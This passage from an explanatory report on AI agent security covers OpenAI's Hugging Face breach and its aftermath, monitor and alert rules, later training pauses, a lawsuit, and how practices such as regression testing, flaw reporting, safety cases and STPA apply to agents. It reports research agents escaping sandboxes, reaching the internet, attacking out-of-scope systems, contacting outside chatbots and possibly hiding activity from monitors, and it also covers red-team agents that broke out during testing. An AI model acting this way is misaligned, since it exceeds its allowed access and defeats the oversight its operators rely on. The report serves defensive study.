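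| Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests | Monitors cover all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff let the run continue after an alert | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Different teams saw different warnings | Common rules say what to escalate, who must respond and who can stop or restart a run |
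| Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Training rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely |

The 30-minute rule addresses the clearest mistake. On 27 June, responders had already confirmed the alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe. The rule also depends on people answering alerts, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end a run when nobody does.

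Stopping a model also requires knowing everywhere it is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version.

### OpenAI's estimates of what would have worked

OpenAI argues from its own preliminary experiments that the safeguards in its products would have caught much of this behaviour. METR and Redwood were not commissioned to review those experiments.

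In one experiment, models attempted ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from Codex instead of the simpler instructions used for testing. With this setup, the rate at which they compromised out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of the original. In another experiment, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

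The technical report gives no false alarm rate for the reviewer. A reviewer that also flagged most of the attacks a hacking test permits would catch the intrusion but make the test impossible to run. OpenAI's cyber filters have this problem, because they would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work itself as unsafe.

OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Even if it is right, an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the run continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the breach.

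### The August and September pauses

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen and test its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

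OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training of the most capable models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that it resumed without internet access.

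Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new set-up. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws and mistakes in the settings. OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found. It also says it found no easy way for agents to both get online and hide their activity from its monitors, though this doesn't mean that no route remains.

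### Outside criticism and California's lawsuit

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, which the company never intended to release. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the most serious ones, including how training produced the behaviour. METR's own commission at OpenAI did not cover that question.

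California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

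No court has tested the allegations. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but the number of incidents can't be determined from the number of organisations.

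The complaint also describes how the new safeguards performed on 20 September, when an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is correct, the monitor worked much better than in July, but the response took four times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts.

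## Which software safety practices carry over to AI and which need changing

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI cut high-risk sandboxes off from the internet and tightened its rules on alerts, as any company might after a break-in. It also changed how it trains its models, a step with no close equivalent in ordinary software. An organisation that runs agents has to work out which of its existing safety practices still work and which rely on assumptions that are no longer true.

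The Five Eyes agencies expect most software safety practices to carry over to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats. The agencies advise organisations to protect AI within their existing security frameworks rather than treat it as a separate discipline.

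Christodorescu and colleagues are less confident. Computer security relies on a few components that must work correctly every time. For example, a processor can mark part of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there as a program. An agent's security often relies on its model in the same way, but training a model never to do something only makes that behaviour unlikely. The researchers compare this to memory protection that works most of the time, and suspect that nobody can build a provable defence on such a component.

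The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The agencies concede that agents can respond differently to identical prompts and that rules designed for people don't always suit agents. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that familiar techniques still stop many attacks. The Frontier Model Forum says conventional controls suit an agent's tools and the environment it runs in, but that the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict. Limits that a database enforces therefore work against an agent much as they do against any other program, but practices that depend on predicting what the model will do need changing.

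### Five assumptions that agents break

Familiar safety practices rest on some or all of these assumptions:

- The program is fixed. Engineers can read ordinary software before it runs, but an agent decides on its steps as it goes, and anything it reads can change them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages, which load new code while someone is using them. Browsers track where that code came from and restrict what it can reach. Agents have no equally reliable way to do this with instructions.
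- A developer knows what the program needs. With an agent, nobody knows until a user makes a request, and the request may leave out much of what matters.
- Faults are repeatable. An agent may fail once and then succeed ten times on the same task.
- The component doesn't search for ways round a limit. An accounting program that can't open a file reports an error. An agent may look for another route, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a tendency towards reward hacking can lead agents to evade security rules.
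- A defect can be patched alone. Engineers can usually correct one fault in a program and leave the rest as it was, but a model has no separate part for each behaviour.

The table tests eight practices against these assumptions.

| Practice | Assumption most at risk | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A developer knows what the program needs | Well once someone has written the permissions, because a service can refuse a forbidden action whatever the agent intended. |
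| Isolation | The component doesn't search for ways round a limit | Well, but operators have to close indirect routes that ordinary software would never have tried. |
| Regression tests | Faults are repeatable | Only with many repetitions, because an agent can pass a test once by luck. |
| Staged release | The program is fixed | Well, provided that new instructions, tools and data go through the stages too. |
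| Rollback | A defect can be patched alone | Partly, because the old model brings back its old faults and the agent's memory may still contain the new model's errors. |
| Component inventories | The program is fixed | Partly, because a list can identify the model but can't describe how it will behave. |
| Vulnerability reporting | Faults are repeatable, and a defect can be patched alone | Poorly, because a faulty behaviour may depend on the harness and there may be no corrected version to install. |
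| Incident reviews | Faults are repeatable | Partly, because logs show what the agent did, but a rerun may turn out differently. |

Regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't returned, need many more runs when the fault appears only some of the time. An agent with a fault that appears in 1 of 20 runs passes a single test 95% of the time. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A company with 200 such tests would need 11,800 runs after every change to the model, instructions or tools.

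Incident reviewers can't rely on reruns to find a cause. Anthropic's internal research model from the Irregular incidents stopped its attack in the original run, but usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it. A reviewer who saw only the original transcript might have concluded that the model could recognise a real target and stop. Several reruns give a better estimate of how the model tends to behave, but they don't establish why it stopped the first time.

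### Retraining a model and patching a line of code

CrowdStrike's engineers traced the 2024 crashes to a single mismatch and added a check to stop it from crashing the sensor again. Other engineers can read the check, and it works the same way every time.

Suppose instead that the online shop's address agent swaps flat and house numbers in 1 of 100 emails because of how its model reads addresses. No line of code contains the mistake. The model's developer can train the model on examples of correct answers, which slightly adjusts many of the model's internal numbers. The developer then has to measure whether the fault has become rarer. By the 3/n bound, 300 clean runs are only just enough to show that the rate has fallen below 1 in 100. It takes 3,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

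Retraining can also make other behaviour worse. Suppose the developer tracks 500 behaviours, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting noticeably worse. On average five will, and the chance that none does is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

The 1% figure is invented, but Yang and colleagues observed the problem in a real model. Safety training made one small model choose unnecessarily powerful tools more often.

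Software patches, like model retraining, have side effects, but suppliers often issue a security fix for an older version of a program without changing its other features. Customers who want a retrained model have to accept all its other changes. They must choose between a model with a known fault and one with faults they haven't found yet, and their earlier test results are no longer enough to decide between them.

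Retraining has one advantage over a patch because it may also correct related mistakes that nobody has listed, such as swapped postcodes. A patch usually fixes only the fault an engineer has found.

The shop can't retrain a supplier's model, and often doesn't need to. Its address tool could check each new address against a postal database and reject any that doesn't exist. That would catch most swapped numbers from the day the shop installs it, whichever model the agent runs. Giving the agent a new instruction is just as quick but less dependable. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, one extra sentence about scope prevented most but not all of the full attacks.

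A fix outside the model works only if it removes the opportunity, not just one way of using it. OpenAI's repair of its package service in July failed because the service was still connected to the internet. Disconnecting it would have been a better first step than repairing the flaw or retraining the model, though retraining would still have been worthwhile to guard against routes that nobody had noticed.

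### Sharing reports of behavioural faults

The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the usual way to publicly identify security flaws in ordinary software. It gives each known flaw a number and a record of the affected products and versions. The TanStack compromise, for example, is CVE-2026-45321. A company can compare the listed versions with its own inventory and install a corrected version if it is affected.

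A faulty behaviour is much harder to record in this way. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often treated an automatic reply as permission to go beyond its scope. A company that runs Astra would want to know whether this also happens with its own harness, which may send a different reply, and on its own tasks, which are probably easier. The fault may also affect other developers' models. The record would need to describe the whole set-up and give a failure rate, because a label of "affected" or "not affected" would be too crude.

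*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. It found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A researcher who wants to warn everyone therefore has to fill in many forms, each with 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

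The forms also leave out details that developers need to reproduce a fault, such as the exact model version and how the person reached it, whether through a website, the API or another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind its software equivalent.

The FLARE-AI system lets someone write one report about an AI flaw and send it to several developers, databases and security bodies in a format that software can sort. It starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. Interviews with 49 experts helped improve the design, but no study has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

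*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would forward reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to everything about cybersecurity. This would help reports reach the right organisations, but developers would still have to be willing to pass on reports that embarrass them.

A test may be the most useful thing to share about a behavioural fault. If AISI's scenarios came with the report, the company running Astra could try them in its own harness and count the failures. However, a test for a prompt injection also shows an attacker what to write. A fixed publication deadline could leave customers exposed, because retraining may take longer than a software patch and remove only some of the fault. The finder could share a prompt injection test privately with developers first.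 A fault that needs no attacker, such as deleting the wrong backups, is better suited to immediate publication, since customers can add a limit or a backup of their own.

### What ordinary software can take from AI safety

AI developers and researchers have also adopted practices that ordinary software companies could use more widely. One is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers borrowed the idea from safety-critical industries.

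A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. CrowdStrike could have started with the claim that a new data file would not crash customers' computers. If the company had had to explain in writing why earlier releases supported that claim, it might have noticed that none of those releases used the input that later caused the crash.

A safety case can also make a weak argument look thorough. Mylius points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that a safety case can't provide high assurance unless someone has looked systematically for hazards. The AI companies' published frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method. A reviewer should therefore ask how the company identified hazards before judging how well it has dealt with those hazards.

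Release thresholds tie the required safeguards to what a model can do. A developer measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and has to strengthen its safeguards if the result passes a set level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve AI companies with such policies. The policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release.

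A company that uses agents can set its own thresholds. It might decide that any model able to break into a copy of its network must run in a virtual machine with no internet access. Such a rule would have made a difference with GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's simulated network when the previous model could not. For ordinary software, a threshold could depend on reach, so that an update that runs in the kernel of a million computers requires a longer canary release than one that changes a menu.

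A threshold works only if the company measures the model's capabilities in time and acts on the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. By then, the existing safeguards had already proved too weak for the model.

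Models can also test security continuously. Many companies hire people to attack their systems once or twice a year, so a mistake in the settings can remain until the next test. An agent could try the same attacks after every change. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in this and proposes that developers train their systems against simulated attackers. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI's agents found several ways out of its rebuilt sandboxes while staff could still close them.

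The testing agent needs the same precautions as any other agent, and probably stricter ones, because the intrusions during Irregular's and AISI's tests came from agents whose job was to find weaknesses. A company also needs enough engineers to fix the flaws the agent finds, or it will only accumulate a longer and more sensitive list of them.

### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding hazards before an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, began developing it in 2004. Older methods mostly ask how a component might break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed and the combination causes harm. Mylius describes four steps:

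1. List the losses that would be unacceptable and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous.
4. Find out what could cause each dangerous case, and add a rule or safeguard to prevent it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user adds a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the medical treatment in an email to the user's colleagues. This disclosure happens without an attack on the agent or a fault in the calendar or mail tools.

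The losses here include the user's privacy and the colleagues' time. The agent controls the calendar and the mail tool. The table shows the third step applied to the agent's command to email colleagues about a moved meeting.

| How the command could be unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | Colleagues go to the meeting at the old time |
| The agent gives it in a harmful form | The email reveals the medical appointment |
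| The agent gives it too early | The email announces a new time, but the calendar then rejects the change |
| The agent stops too soon | Three of five colleagues receive the email |

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the agent might reveal the appointment. The calendar tool returns every event in full, and a polite email about a moved meeting often gives a reason. Doshi and colleagues turn the answer into a rule that emails must leave out anything that should be kept private from the recipient, unless the user agrees to share it. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee after each change, so it can't protect privacy by telling nobody. Software outside the agent would enforce both rules.

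Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. A program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when it checked all sequences up to a set length with the rules in place. The result depends on correct labels for what is private, and the researchers had not yet built the software for a working agent. They chose an agent with one narrow job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything.

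The best evidence that STPA helps comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". According to slides from a Google talk published by the computing association USENIX (2025), engineers working on Google Maps have since found and fixed design flaws before they caused incidents. Google is judging its own work in both cases, and nobody can confirm that an incident would have happened without the analysis.

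*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a fairer comparison, though a small one, in which 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students identified more safety requirements with STPA than with two older methods, one that works backwards from an accident and one that works forwards from each component's failure. STPA also took beginners longer. The experiment didn't test whether the extra requirements would prevent accidents, and none of these studies measured whether agents cause less harm after an STPA analysis.

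STPA is also laborious and hard to learn. Google found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) says that the number of items to record can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models for some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues, however, that a model trusted to find hazards is itself part of the safety system, and applies STPA to the analysis tool as well.

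Even a rough drawing can be useful, because Google's engineers often found that teams had designed the commands carefully but neglected the feedback. OpenAI had a similar gap in July, when information some staff had about the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders of the response. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends STPA for agents, along with CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. USENIX reports that Google also uses CAST. An organisation can start with the most serious losses on its list. The online shop, for example, would analyse the command that deletes customer records before the one that corrects an address.
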